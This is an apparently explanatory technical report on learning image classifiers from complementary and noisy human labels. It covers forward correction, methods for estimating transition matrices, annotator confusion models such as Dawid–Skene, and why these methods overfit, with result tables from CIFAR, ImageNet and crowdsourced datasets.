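On CIFAR-10, the loss −log(1 − p[k]) reached 58.6% with mild bias but only 24.0% with strong bias. Forward correction with the true matrix rose from 66.4% to 80.0%. *libcll* cautions that such comparisons are not entirely fair, because the matrix gives forward correction extra information about the true labels.

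The information in the matrix seems to matter more than the method. Gao and Zhang tested forward correction on handwritten digits with the same strong bias, but gave it no information about that bias. A network with one hidden layer scored 20.4%, and their own weighted loss scored 21.1%. In *libcll*'s experiments, which used a similar network on the same digits, forward correction with the true matrix scored 96.2%. The two projects tuned their networks differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 76 percentage points.

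### Early results on synthetic labels

Yu and colleagues had already found this pattern when they introduced forward correction for complementary labels. They used datasets with known true labels and sampled one complementary label per picture from transition matrices they had invented. One setting used uniform labels. For mild bias, they split the wrong classes into three groups that received 60%, 30% and 10% of the labels. For strong bias, they allowed only three of the nine wrong classes as labels for each true class, with randomly chosen probabilities.

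The table shows accuracy on test pictures when the algorithm had the true matrix. For comparison, the table also includes the 2017 method of Ishida and colleagues, which assumes uniform labels.

| Dataset and method | Uniform | Mild bias | Strong bias | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, forward correction | 73.38% | 78.80% | 85.32% | 90.78% |
| CIFAR-10, method for uniform labels | 41.19% | 42.97% | 18.12% | 90.78% |
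| Handwritten digits, forward correction | 97.18% | 97.65% | 98.63% | 99.12% |
| Handwritten digits, method for uniform labels | 86.59% | 76.03% | 29.12% | 99.12% |

Forward correction improved as the labels became more uneven. With strong bias, it came within 5.5 percentage points of training on true labels on CIFAR-10 and within half a point on the digits. The method for uniform labels did badly under strong bias on both datasets.

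Yu and colleagues suggest that biased labels leave less uncertainty for the algorithm to resolve. A rough calculation supports this. If all ten labels are equally common overall, a mildly biased complementary label carries about 0.44 bits of information about the true class, compared with 0.15 for a uniform one. If each class has only three possible labels, all equally likely, a label carries about 1.74 bits. An algorithm can use the extra information only if it knows the matrix.

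Strong bias also reduced the amount of data needed. Yu and colleagues trained on between 5,000 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy rose faster with strongly biased labels than with uniform ones. With 100 classes, training failed to converge in the uniform and mild settings. When they allowed only five labels per class, forward correction reached 62.84% accuracy, compared with 69.55% with true labels. On 200 classes from Tiny ImageNet, the figures were 52.71% and 63.26%.

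These results made it reasonable to expect that modeling the bias would solve the problem, but the experimental conditions were close to ideal. The computer drew every label from a fixed matrix, so the labels were never false and never depended on the individual picture. The algorithm that produced the figures above also had the exact matrix. Unlimited data was the only one of the theorem's main conditions that the experiments clearly lacked.

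Yu and colleagues also used early stopping in the CIFAR-10 experiments to avoid overfitting. They don't report accuracies for the last epoch, so the overfitting gap is unknown.

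## How is the bias measured when true labels are missing?

Wang and colleagues could fill in the CLImage matrices by counting, because every photograph already had a true label. People who collect complementary labels to avoid paying for true ones have to estimate the matrix. The weak labels alone are not enough to estimate it, so every method also uses a few true labels, an assumption about the pictures, or several people's answers about each item.

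### Why the labels alone are not enough

Suppose a collection includes many similar, badly lit photographs of small animals. Of their labels, 42% are "not airplane", 38% "not automobile", 4% "not cat" and 16% "not bird". The four-class matrix produces exactly these percentages if 80% of the animals are cats and 20% are birds. But the percentages would be the same if every animal were a cat and annotators wrongly chose "not cat" 4% of the time. Collecting more labels would make the percentages more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

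Weak labels reveal only the product Tᵀp, which combines the annotators' habits (T) with the class probabilities (p). Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, point out that many pairs of T and p can give the same product. One such pair treats the weak labels as the classes and sets T to the identity matrix. For complementary labels, that would mean everyone who said "not cat" was looking at a cat. This is absurd but fits the data perfectly, and only an outside assumption about the annotators' honesty excludes it. Yu and colleagues conclude that estimating the matrix is impossible without auxiliary information.

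Clear pictures would settle whether the 4% comes from annotators' mistakes or from birds among the dark photographs. If annotators never label an unmistakable cat "not cat", it probably comes from the birds.

### Anchor points and small samples with true labels

An anchor point is an item whose class is certain. If x is an anchor point for class j, then p[j] is 1 and every other class probability is 0, so only one term of the usual sum remains:

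P(weak label k | x) = p[1]T[1,k] + … + p[K]T[K,k] = T[j,k].

The chances of the weak labels for that picture are therefore row j of the matrix. We cannot observe these chances directly, because a picture usually has only one or a few labels. Yu and colleagues train a network to predict the weak label from the picture, without any correction, and use its predictions for the anchor points as estimates of the rows. If the network outputs (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2) for a clear photograph of a cat, those four numbers are the estimated cat row.

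To find anchor points, they gave true labels by hand to five or ten easy pictures per class (50 or 100 in total for ten classes) and averaged the network's predictions over those pictures. Counting the weak labels on the same pictures would be much less accurate. With five pictures per class and one label each, every entry would be a multiple of 0.2, and at least four of the nine permissible labels would seem never to occur. The network can do better because it learns from the labels of thousands of similar pictures.

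The sample can consist of ordinary pictures with known classes rather than easy ones. Kye, Choi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning with Noisy Labels by Efficient Transition Matrix Estimation*, average the predicted noisy labels over such a sample at every training step. Their derivation assumes that the true class gives no further information about the weak label once we know the picture. Ambiguous pictures can break this assumption. Averaging correct predictions over the cats among the dark photographs would give the row (0.42, 0.38, 0.04, 0.16), so ambiguity would appear in the estimate as a 4% error rate.

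A small sample also gives weak guarantees. One term in Kye and colleagues' bound on the chance of an error larger than ε is 2exp(−2ε²m), where m is the number of true labels per class. For an error of 0.1, reducing this term to 5% takes about 185 true labels per class. With five, the term is greater than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Such bounds are pessimistic, though, and Kye and colleagues found that small samples did not necessarily reduce the final classifier's accuracy.

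### The problem of an overconfident network

Estimating the matrix this way is partly circular. The matrix is meant to correct a network trained on weak labels, but its entries come from another network trained on the same labels without correction. If that other network memorizes its training set, its prediction for each picture approaches 100% for the label that picture received. A clear airplane labeled "not cat" then gives the row (0, 0, 1, 0) instead of (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Averaging the predictions for five memorized airplanes is no better than counting their five labels.

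The matrix limits how high or low the correct probability of a weak label can be. No entry in the four-class matrix exceeds 0.5, so a network that predicts any weak label with more than 50% probability must be overconfident. But the network can't use this limit because the matrix is still unknown. Zhang and colleagues found that networks were significantly more overconfident when estimating the probabilities of noisy labels than of clean ones.

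Detecting anchor points from a network's own predictions can make the estimated matrix very inaccurate. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, half the labels were wrong, spread evenly over the other classes. Forward correction used anchor points detected this way, and on average 47.6% of the probability in each row of its estimated matrix was in the wrong cells. A matrix that assumed no label errors would have misplaced about 50%. When 40% of each class's labels had changed to one particular wrong class, the estimated matrix misplaced 39.1%, compared with 40% for the no-error matrix.

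Forward correction with these estimates therefore made little difference to accuracy. It reached 76.2% in the first experiment and 65.4% in the second, compared with 75.7% and 65.5% without correction.

More data may not solve the problem. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (de Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) notes that one poor prediction can spoil the anchor method's estimate, because the method estimates a whole row of the transition matrix from a single picture. In the paper's experiments on letters and handwritten digits, the method's error stopped falling as the sample grew.

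They instead select a group of items likely to carry a given noisy label, and count the labels in that group using data set aside for the purpose. The classifier only has to find a suitable group, so its probabilities need not be accurate. A larger group makes the count more stable but includes more items from other classes. The method's error kept falling with more data.

The guarantee depends on each noisy label being more likely for examples of its own class than for examples of any other class. It does not apply to complementary labels, because a label such as "not cat" is least likely for a cat.

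For complementary labels, a simpler precaution is to stop training the estimating network early, using held-out weak labels to test how well it predicts weak labels. This requires no true labels, though the classifier itself may still need them.

### What a wrong matrix costs

Yu and colleagues also ran the forward-correction experiments described earlier using a matrix estimated from anchor points. The table shows the accuracies with the estimated and true matrices, and the difference in percentage points.

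| Dataset and bias | True matrix | Estimated matrix | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 73.38% | 42.96% | 30.42 |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 78.80% | 70.56% | 8.24 |
| CIFAR-10, strong | 85.32% | 84.60% | 0.72 |
| Digits, uniform | 97.18% | 96.33% | 0.85 |
| Digits, mild | 97.65% | 97.04% | 0.61 |
| Digits, strong | 98.63% | 98.61% | 0.02 |
| CIFAR, 100 classes, strong | 62.84% | 60.27% | 2.57 |
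| Tiny ImageNet, strong | 52.71% | 49.70% | 3.01 |

On CIFAR-10, estimating the matrix lowered accuracy by 30 points with uniform labels and by less than one point with strong bias. Yu and colleagues explain that with uniform labels, the network predicted the weak labels poorly, so the estimated matrix was poor.

The rows of the matrices suggest why. With uniform labels, the airplane and cat rows differ in only two cells, where one row has 0 and the other has 1/9. To measure the airplane row, the network has to learn that one of the ten labels never occurs on airplanes. If it doesn't, it predicts 10% for every label on every picture, and all the rows come out the same. Forward correction then cannot learn anything, because its predicted weak labels no longer depend on the class.

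Under strong bias, each class has three possible labels, and two classes share only about one of them on average. The network can easily learn such large differences, and an error of a few percentage points barely obscures them. Uniform labels do not always cause trouble. In the digit data, pictures of the same digit look so alike that the network can still detect the missing label.

The loss in the uniform case is also avoidable. If a computer chose the wrong classes at random, as in the yes/no procedure, each off-diagonal cell is known to be 1/9 and doesn't need to be estimated. The cells aren't known in advance when people choose the labels. The CLImage procedure prevents any one label from appearing on more than 40% of photographs in a ten-class dataset, so its matrices are probably closer to the mild case than to the strong one. If so, estimation could hurt performance on human labels,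 though the 8-point loss comes from synthetic labels and may not carry over.

### Assumptions about the pictures

Researchers working on noisy labels have tried to do without true labels. Zhang and colleagues start from the fact that passing class probabilities through a transition matrix can only make them more alike. They measure the difference between two sets of probabilities by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. An image that is certainly an airplane and one that is certainly a cat have a distance of 1, but their weak-label probabilities in the four-class matrix, (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2), have a distance of only 0.6.

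The right explanation should therefore be the one that fits the labels while making the class probabilities of different pictures as distinct as possible. Zhang and colleagues learn the matrix and the classifier together, and reward the network for making its predictions more distinct. They prove that this recovers the true matrix with enough data if anchor points exist, even if no one identifies those points.

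In the CIFAR-10 experiment with half the labels wrong, this reduced the matrix error from 47.6% to 3.2% and raised accuracy from 76.2% to 82.6%. When 40% of the labels had moved to one particular wrong class, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 89.8%. The same version worked badly for that kind of noise with 100 classes, leaving a matrix error of 37.8%. A version with a different rule for updating the matrix only lowered that error to 29.5%.

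A related method, VolMinNet, does not need anchor points because it assumes that the class probabilities are varied enough. It minimizes the logarithm of the matrix's determinant while fitting the labels (Lin, Yao and colleagues, *Do We Need to Penalize Variance of Losses*, 2022). This selects the most compact set of rows that can still explain the data.

Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume instead that each picture belongs to the same true class as its two nearest neighbors, measured by the features a network extracts rather than by pixels. If this holds, any disagreement between neighbors' labels must come from annotation errors.

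For example, two classes might be equally common and have labels that are wrong with the same probability e. Two neighbors have the same label if both labels are right or both are wrong, which has probability (1 − e)² + e². If 68% of neighboring pairs agree, e is either 0.2 or 0.8, and assuming that most labels are right, it is 0.2. When the two classes differ in frequency and error rate, pairs no longer provide enough equations, but groups of three do. Zhu and colleagues prove that groups of three are enough for any number of classes if the matrix is invertible and has its largest entries on the diagonal.

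They tested this on human labels by paying Mechanical Turk workers 10 cents per image to label each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images once. Their estimated matrix put about 5% of the probability in each row in the wrong cells. Forward correction with this matrix reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 86.8% with a matrix estimated from anchor points and 83.5% without correction, so a better estimate did help with real annotators. But Co-teaching, in which two networks select training examples for each other, reached 90.4% without any matrix. These accuracies are from the best epoch, so they do not measure how much the models overfitted later.

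The neighbor assumption becomes less reliable as noise increases, because the features come from a network trained on the noisy labels. With features learned from clean labels, nearly all CIFAR-10 pictures shared their class with both neighbors. The share fell to 89% when a fifth of the labels were wrong and 80% when two-fifths were. With 100 classes, it was 68% when two-fifths of the labels were wrong.

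Complementary labels would make this approach harder still, because neighbors' labels would contain far less information about the matrix. With ten classes and 20% evenly spread noise, two pictures of the same class have the same noisy label about 64% of the time, compared with 10% for two unrelated pictures. With uniform complementary labels, the figures are 11% and 10%.

### Several annotators for each item

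If several people label the same item, their disagreements reveal something about their reliability. Dawid and Skene proposed a model for this in 1979, and *Understanding the Essence* (2025) credits them as the first to describe each annotator's expertise with a confusion matrix. This matrix is one person's transition matrix and gives the probability of each answer for each true class. The model assumes that people make mistakes independently, given the true class.

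The true classes and the confusion matrices are both unknown at the start, so the method alternates between estimating one and estimating the other. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each label many photographs of cats and birds. All three agree on 47% of the photographs. Ann alone disagrees on 11%, Ben alone on 21% and Cara alone on 21%. The two animals are equally common, and these percentages are the same for both.

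We can start by treating the majority vote as the true class. Ann matches it 89% of the time, so both rows of her confusion matrix have 0.89 for the right answer and 0.11 for the wrong one. Ben and Cara each match it 79% of the time.

The next step uses these matrices to recalculate the probability that each photograph shows a bird. For example, Ann called one photograph a bird and the others called it a cat. If it shows a bird, the chance of these three answers is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. If it shows a cat, the chance is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. The probability of a bird is therefore 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or about 36%.

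We then recount each annotator's right and wrong answers, treating this photograph as 36% bird and 64% cat. Ben's and Cara's estimated accuracy drops to 75%, because some of the cases in which they outvoted Ann now count partly against them. With the new matrices, the probability of a bird rises to 46%, and after another round it just passes 50%. It eventually settles at 78%, with an estimated accuracy of 95% for Ann and 70% for the other two. Without using any true labels, we have found that the majority was probably wrong about this photograph.

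The independence assumption is essential because if Ben and Cara shared a habit, such as calling every dark silhouette a cat, their agreement would look like evidence of accuracy. With complementary labels, a majority vote also cannot supply the starting point, because three people who say "not cat", "not cat" and "not bird" have not voted for any class.

### Do annotator matrices capture skill or quirks?

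*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested the Dawid–Skene model on six datasets labelled by people. It scored the inferred labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed items and false alarms. Compared with majority voting, the model raised F1 from 0.81 to 0.84 on Dopanim (photographs of look-alike animals), from 0.69 to 0.77 on music genres, and from 0.89 to 0.92 on the sentiment of film reviews. In these cases, the individual matrices must have captured real patterns in people's labelling errors.

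The model made almost no difference on CIFAR10H, where about 51 people labeled each picture and the majority was right more than 99% of the time. On CIFAR10N, with three labels per picture, it did slightly worse than majority voting (0.908 against 0.912). A ten-class confusion matrix has 90 free entries (nine in each of ten rows), but the average CIFAR10N annotator gave only about 200 labels, so many entries must be estimated from two labels or fewer.

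Neural versions learn the matrices and the classifier together. Crowd Layer adds a separate matrix for each annotator after the classifier, and trains the matrix and classifier to predict that annotator's labels. This is forward correction with learned matrices. The table compares the F1 on new items of classifiers trained on majority votes, on Dawid–Skene labels, or with Crowd Layer.

| Dataset | Labels per annotator | Free entries per matrix | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Crowd Layer |
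|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dopanim | 2,603 | 210 | 0.798 | 0.819 | 0.708 |
| Music genres | 67 | 90 | 0.635 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Film reviews | 137 | 2 | 0.688 | 0.695 | 0.705 |
| Textual entailment | 34 | 2 | 0.682 | 0.680 | 0.687 |
| CIFAR10H | 200 | 90 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.837 |
| CIFAR10N | 201 | 90 | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.917 |

Crowd Layer did worst on Dopanim, but this dataset has about 12 labels for every free entry, so a shortage of labels doesn't fully explain the result. The same annotations improved the classifier when the Dawid–Skene model processed them first, so they contained useful information about the annotators that joint training did not use. One possible reason is the ambiguity between T and p, since joint training can make the matrices learn part of what the classifier should learn. Poor settings could also be responsible, because Wullschleger and colleagues did not tune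 any of the methods. Crowd Layer's results on Dopanim and CIFAR10H also varied a lot from run to run.

Wullschleger and colleagues also found that using a detailed, fitted error matrix for each annotator made training unstable in their own joint method. They instead spread each annotator's errors evenly over the wrong classes and learned only how often each annotator was right. This simpler model scored about 0.92 on CIFAR10H, compared with 0.889 for a classifier trained on true labels. Training on the share of votes for each class, without annotator matrices, reached 0.909, so most of the improvement came from keeping the disagreement between annotators rather than from modeling who disagreed.

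They also tested memorization directly by changing the labels of 10% of the training items in the music and textual entailment datasets. They shifted all the annotators' answers on an item together, so that a wrong class got the support the true class had before. Only one method both memorized fewer of these labels than majority voting and predicted better on new items, and the improvement in prediction was not statistically significant. That method used estimates of item difficulty to decide when to show each item to the classifier, and did not pass predictions through annotator matrices.

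More detailed matrices seem to make the estimation problem worse. *Meta-learning Representations for Learning from Multiple Annotators* (2025) compared its model, which gives each annotator one matrix, with methods that let the matrix vary from item to item. The simpler model performed much better, which the paper attributes to the more complex matrices being hard to estimate from limited data. Other methods reduce the number of entries to learn. *crowd-hpo* (2025) describes matrices that use a single number for each annotator's accuracy, whatever the class. *Understanding the Essence* proposes a small set of prototype matrices that all annotators share, so the method only has to learn how closely each annotator resembles each prototype.

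## Do these methods overfit on labels collected from people?

Forward correction overfits on the CLImage labels, and with ten classes it overfits more when it uses the correct transition matrix than when it uses the uniform one. The correct matrix produces a better classifier with early stopping but a worse one after the full 300 epochs.

### How the experiments worked

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network with 18 layers. Each photograph had one complementary label, the first of the three that workers had given. The researchers used data augmentation, randomly flipping and cropping the photographs in every epoch, which makes individual pictures harder to memorize. They used held-out true labels to choose the best epoch and the learning rate, which sets how much the network changes after each batch. They ran every experiment four times with different random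 seeds and averaged the accuracy on test photographs.

The experiments tested two versions of forward correction. The uniform version used the uniform matrix, and the informed version used the empirical matrix, made by counting the human labels for each true class. For comparison, the experiments also included training on artificial uniform labels without errors.

The empirical matrix is about as accurate as a class-by-class table can be. Each of the ten CIFAR classes has roughly 5,000 training photographs, so the sampling error in a typical entry is only about half a percentage point. If the informed version does badly, poorly estimated class averages are not the reason.

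### Accuracy with early stopping

The table shows the benchmark results. The last column gives the accuracy of ordinary training on true labels.

| Dataset | Artificial labels, uniform matrix | Human labels, uniform matrix | Human labels, empirical matrix | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 64.19% | 34.83% | 38.13% | 82.80% |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 21.54% | 8.03% | 20.27% | 63.80% |
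| ImageNet, 10 classes | 36.30% | 23.85% | 30.15% | 68.70% |
| ImageNet, 20 classes | 12.57% | 6.33% | 10.60% | 63.90% |

Human labels were much harder to learn from than artificial ones. With the uniform matrix, accuracy on the ten CIFAR classes fell by 29 percentage points, and using the empirical matrix recovered only about a ninth of that loss. On the twenty CIFAR classes, the empirical matrix recovered about nine-tenths of the loss, so its accuracy with human labels was almost as high as the uniform matrix's with error-free artificial labels. The ImageNet results are less precise because those datasets have only 500 training photographs and 50 test photographs per class.

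The empirical matrix also has an advantage with networks other than ResNet18. Wang and colleagues tried three larger networks as well, and compared the informed version with the loss −log(1 − p[k]), which is equivalent to forward correction with the uniform matrix. Across four networks and four datasets, the informed version scored higher in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was DenseNet121 on the ten CIFAR classes, where it scored 27.09% against 31.42%.

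The informed version's lead of 3.3 points on the ten human-labeled CIFAR classes may not come from modeling bias, because a difference of about three points can arise without any bias in the labels. On the artificial labels for ten classes, the empirical matrix is almost identical to the uniform one, yet the informed version scored 61.32% and the uniform version 64.19%.

Comparisons between projects are even less reliable. In the tests of larger networks, the informed version reached 27.60% on the ten CIFAR classes with ResNet34, while *libcll* reports 39.25% for forward correction with the same kind of network and the same dataset. Differences in tuning or code must account for most of the 12-point gap, so it is safest to compare methods within one project.

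### Accuracy at the last epoch

Early stopping hides any overfitting after the best epoch. *CLCIFAR* (Wang, Lin and Lin, 2023), an earlier report on the two CIFAR datasets, also gives the accuracy at the last epoch. The table combines its results for one label per photograph with its tests using more labels and no data augmentation. The accuracies differ somewhat from those in the later benchmark, possibly because the earlier experiments drew one of each photograph's three labels at random.

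| Human labels | Uniform matrix, early stopping | Uniform matrix, last epoch | Empirical matrix, early stopping | Empirical matrix, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes, one label | 36.83% | 34.09% | 38.90% | 28.88% |
| 10 classes, two labels | 41.53% | 41.95% | 47.07% | 34.33% |
| 10 classes, three labels | 45.18% | 42.88% | 49.76% | 37.84% |
| 10 classes, one label, no augmentation | 25.59% | 21.29% | 28.30% | 14.97% |
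| 20 classes, one label | 8.27% | 7.47% | 20.31% | 16.14% |
| 20 classes, three labels | 10.27% | 8.15% | 24.19% | 15.54% |
| 20 classes, one label, no augmentation | 7.32% | 6.91% | 14.67% | 6.82% |

On ten classes with one label, the informed version leads the uniform version by 2.1 points with early stopping but trails it by 5.2 at the last epoch. Its overfitting gap is 10.0 points, compared with 2.7 for the uniform version. The same reversal occurs in every ten-class row.

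The deficit at the last epoch is clearer than the lead with early stopping. Across the four runs with one label, the last-epoch accuracies had standard deviations of 0.65 and 1.16 points, which are small compared with the 5.2-point difference. With early stopping, the standard deviations were 1.57 and 1.17, so the 2.1-point lead could be partly due to chance. But the later benchmark found a similar lead with less variation between runs, and the lead grows to 4.6 points with three labels, so the advantage is probably real.

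Long training does little harm when the labels are uniform and free of errors. On artificial labels of that kind, the uniform version scored 69.79% at its best epoch and 69.17% at its last.

More labels per photograph raised accuracy on ten classes but did not remove the overfitting. The informed version's gap was 10.0 points with one label, 12.7 with two and 11.9 with three. On twenty classes, the extra labels helped only with early stopping. With three labels instead of one, the informed version's best accuracy rose from 20.31% to 24.19%, but its last-epoch accuracy fell from 16.14% to 15.54%. The extra labels were for the same photographs, so the experiment does not show what would happen with more photographs.

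On twenty classes with one label, the informed version had 16.14% accuracy at the last epoch, against 7.47% for the uniform version. The informed version fell further from its peak, but the uniform version had little accuracy to lose, since random guessing would score 5%. Without data augmentation, the informed version peaked at 14.67% and then fell to 6.82%, just below the uniform version.

Wang and colleagues conclude that assuming uniform labels can be a robust choice on ten classes, while the informed version remains the best method on twenty. The choice on ten classes depends on whether early stopping is available. Without augmentation, the accuracy of several methods peaked at around epoch 50 of 300, and further training lowered it.

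The learning rate might explain part of the difference in gaps. The researchers chose it by accuracy on true labels, from values between 0.00001 and 0.001. If the informed version trained at a higher rate than the uniform one, 300 epochs would have taken it further past its peak. Comparing the two versions at equal rates would show how much this matters.

### Other methods on the same labels

Methods that take no matrix also overfit. With one human label per photograph and ten classes, accuracy with Gao and Zhang's weighted loss fell from 34.55% at its best epoch to 28.04% at the last. Accuracy with the 2017 method of Ishida and colleagues, which assumes uniform labels, fell from 35.88% to 24.38%. This drop of 11.5 points is larger than the informed version's.

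Human bias can't be the main cause of the 2017 method's overfitting, because its accuracy dropped by almost the same amount on artificial uniform labels, from 39.29% to 28.20%. The weighted loss had a gap of 3.0 points on artificial labels and 6.5 on human ones. Methods differ in how much they overfit, so a large gap on human labels is evidence about those labels only if the same method has a smaller gap on artificial ones.

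The unbiased risk estimator, the other main way of using the matrix, behaved differently from forward correction. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the repaired estimator with early stopping, the empirical matrix lowered accuracy from 34.72% to 30.23% on the ten CIFAR classes, from 10.49% to 6.17% on the twenty CIFAR classes, and from 22.90% to 13.25% on the ten ImageNet classes. The empirical matrix did slightly better only on the twenty ImageNet classes, where accuracy was under 7% with or without it.

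In the earlier experiments on ten CIFAR classes, the estimator with the empirical matrix was worse than the version with the uniform matrix even at its best epoch, so its poor result did not come mainly from deterioration late in training. Its gap was only 2.2 points, from 30.94% to 28.70%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the repair, which reverses some training steps, also limits overfitting, which would explain the small gap.

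A likely reason for the low accuracy is that the inverse matrix contains large weights. *libcll* also found that using the true matrix did not reliably improve the estimator, and suggests that the matrices were close to having no inverse, which makes the weights very large.

Noise alone can increase the weights. With ten classes and uniform, error-free labels, the difference between the replacement losses for two labels is 9 times the difference between the original losses for those two classes. If 3.93% of labels are false and the rest are uniform, this multiplier rises to about 15. With twenty classes, 2.80% false labels raise it from 19 to about 43. Bias can raise it further, as in the earlier example of the two nearly identical vehicle rows.

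More labels per photograph should reduce this problem, because chance differences average out. With three labels and early stopping, the estimator scored 47.36% on ten classes with the empirical matrix and 47.97% with the uniform one, so the earlier difference almost disappeared. On twenty classes, the version with the empirical matrix still scored only 5.55%.

### Removing the noise and the bias

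Human labels differ from the artificial ones in noise, bias and possibly variation between photographs of the same class. Wang and colleagues removed these differences one at a time, starting with the variation within classes. Removing that variation had little effect on accuracy.

They then removed a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of the false labels from the human datasets. Accuracy rose steadily as they removed more, approaching the level for artificial uniform labels. Only about 2,000 of the 50,000 labels in the ten-class CIFAR dataset are false, yet removing them closed most of a 29-point difference in accuracy between human and uniform labels.

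So few errors can do so much damage because they remove most of the information in the labels. With ten classes and 3.93% errors spread evenly across them, each wrong class becomes the label 10.7% of the time instead of 11.1%, and the true class 3.9% of the time instead of never. A label then carries about 0.04 bits of information about the true class, compared with 0.15 without errors, a loss of three-quarters. With twenty classes, an error rate of 2.80% removes nearly nine-tenths of the information.

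In an appendix, Wang and colleagues tested unbiased noise by adding evenly spread errors to artificial uniform labels. Forward correction with the uniform matrix scored 37.1% on ten classes and 7.6% on twenty, close to its results on human labels. The noise level is ambiguous because they give each diagonal entry of the ten-class matrix as 3.93% divided by 10. If that is the chance of a false label within each class, only 0.4% of labels would be false. They probably meant each class's false labels as a share of all labels, which would add up to the human error rate of 3.93%.

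Finally, they tested the effect of bias by running both versions of forward correction on artificial uniform labels with the same noise levels as the partly cleaned human labels. Bias seemed to have a negligible effect on accuracy, but the difference between early stopping and the last epoch was smaller on the unbiased labels. They concluded that noise causes most of the accuracy loss on human labels, and that bias may contribute to overfitting.

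### Does noise explain the lost accuracy?

Two experiments give good evidence for this conclusion with ten classes and the uniform matrix. Adding noise to uniform labels lowered accuracy to about the level for human labels, and removing noise from human labels raised it to nearly the level for uniform labels.

One of Wang and colleagues' arguments for the conclusion is weaker. They note that two accuracy curves for the artificial labels are similar, apparently those for forward correction with the uniform and the empirical matrix. Neither curve involves biased labels, so their similarity mainly shows that giving the algorithm the error rate makes little difference. Measuring the effect of bias requires comparing human and artificial labels at the same noise level.

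On twenty classes, bias does affect accuracy and appears to improve it. The uniform version scored about 8% both on human labels and on artificial labels with noise but no bias, while the informed version reached 20.27% on human labels. If the artificial labels carry as little information as the calculation suggests, correcting for their noise could hardly produce such an improvement, so the informed version must have used the bias.

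The damage from noise also depends on how biased the labels are. When half of the strongly biased labels in *libcll* were random, forward correction still reached 52.7%, even with the wrong matrix, compared with 37.1% for uniform labels with noise. If the random labels fell evenly on all ten classes, about 5% of the whole set was false, slightly more than in the human dataset. Strongly biased labels contain more information, so more of it remains despite the errors.

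The share of the lost accuracy attributed to noise is therefore not fixed, and could have been different if Wang and colleagues had removed the bias before the noise. They acknowledge that they could have done so, and explain that the order they used follows the history of the field, which dealt with uniform labels first, then biased ones, then noisy ones.

The small effect of unmodeled bias may also be specific to this way of collecting labels, because having people choose from four random options limited how uneven the labels could become. Ignoring the bias hurt performance far more with the strongly biased labels in *libcll*.

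### Does bias explain the overfitting?

Comparing the uniform and empirical matrices cannot show whether these methods overfit on labels collected from people, although it produces the most striking numbers. The empirical matrix describes noise as well as bias, so the two versions differ in how they treat both false labels and uneven ones.

Suppose a worker wrongly labels a photograph of a cat "not cat". Under the uniform matrix, the loss grows without limit as the network becomes certain of "cat". Under the empirical matrix, which has an error rate of 3.93% on the diagonal, the loss at certainty is only 3.2. The empirical matrix should therefore push the network less strongly to fit false labels. This suggests that the diagonal is unlikely to cause the extra overfitting, but a test would be needed to confirm it.

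Testing two more matrices would separate the effect of information about noise from the effect of information about bias. A noise-only matrix would have the correct diagonal and equal entries everywhere else. A bias-only matrix would have zeros on the diagonal and the workers' actual preferences in the remaining cells. If the overfitting gap stayed small with the noise-only matrix and grew with the bias-only matrix, the information about bias would be responsible.

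The bias-removal test is better evidence. When the labels are artificial and uniform, the empirical matrix still contains the error rates but no bias. Wang and colleagues found a smaller gap with these labels than with human labels of similar noise, which supports the view that bias contributes to overfitting, but they don't report the gap's size. Part of the difference could also come from evening out the errors, since the workers' errors may have been more common for some classes and pictures than others.

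The fully cleaned human labels are biased but contain no errors, so a large gap on them would show that bias can cause overfitting without noise. Wang and colleagues trained both versions on these labels but discuss the accuracy and not the gap.

### The true labels behind the results

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the empirical matrix is not available in practice and that they supplied it for simplicity. The overfitting is more surprising because it occurs with a better matrix than a user could expect to have, but the accuracies with early stopping are optimistic for the same reason.

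On the ten CIFAR classes, errors in an estimated matrix could cancel the benefit of using one. The informed version beat the uniform version by 3.3 points in the benchmark, but Yu and colleagues lost 8 points by estimating the matrix with mildly biased artificial labels on the same photographs. On twenty classes the informed version led by 12 points, so it would take larger errors to cancel the benefit.

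Mai and colleagues describe a more realistic procedure, in which they estimate the matrix from five true labels per class. They report 39.25% for forward correction on the ten human-labeled CIFAR classes and 19.82% on the twenty. *libcll* reports exactly the same two figures, so they probably come from the same runs, and it is unclear which matrix those runs used. If they used the estimated matrix, the figures would suggest that estimating it barely hurts performance.

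For early stopping, the researchers also used the true labels of 5,000 CIFAR photographs. The accuracy of an ordinary classifier trained on those labels would be a fairer baseline for judging whether the weak labels were worth collecting.

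## Why can a method overfit even when its matrix is right?

The consistency theorem is about what works best for a large group of similar pictures, but a network that can tell the pictures apart can give each one a different answer. Suppose there are 100 clear photographs of cats, labelled in exactly the proportions of the four-class matrix: 40 "not airplane", 40 "not automobile" and 20 "not bird". If the network has to give all 100 the same answer, forward correction's average loss is lowest, at 1.05, when that answer is "cat". If it can answer separately for each photograph, it can call the "not airplane" photographs birds, the "not automobile" ones cats and the "not bird" ones automobiles, which lowers the average loss to 0.78. Sixty of the 100 answers are then wrong, although the matrix is right and no annotator made a mistake.

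With unlimited data the network couldn't do this, because every kind of photograph would come with many different labels. In a real training set, a photograph usually has one label, and the network sees the same label in every epoch.

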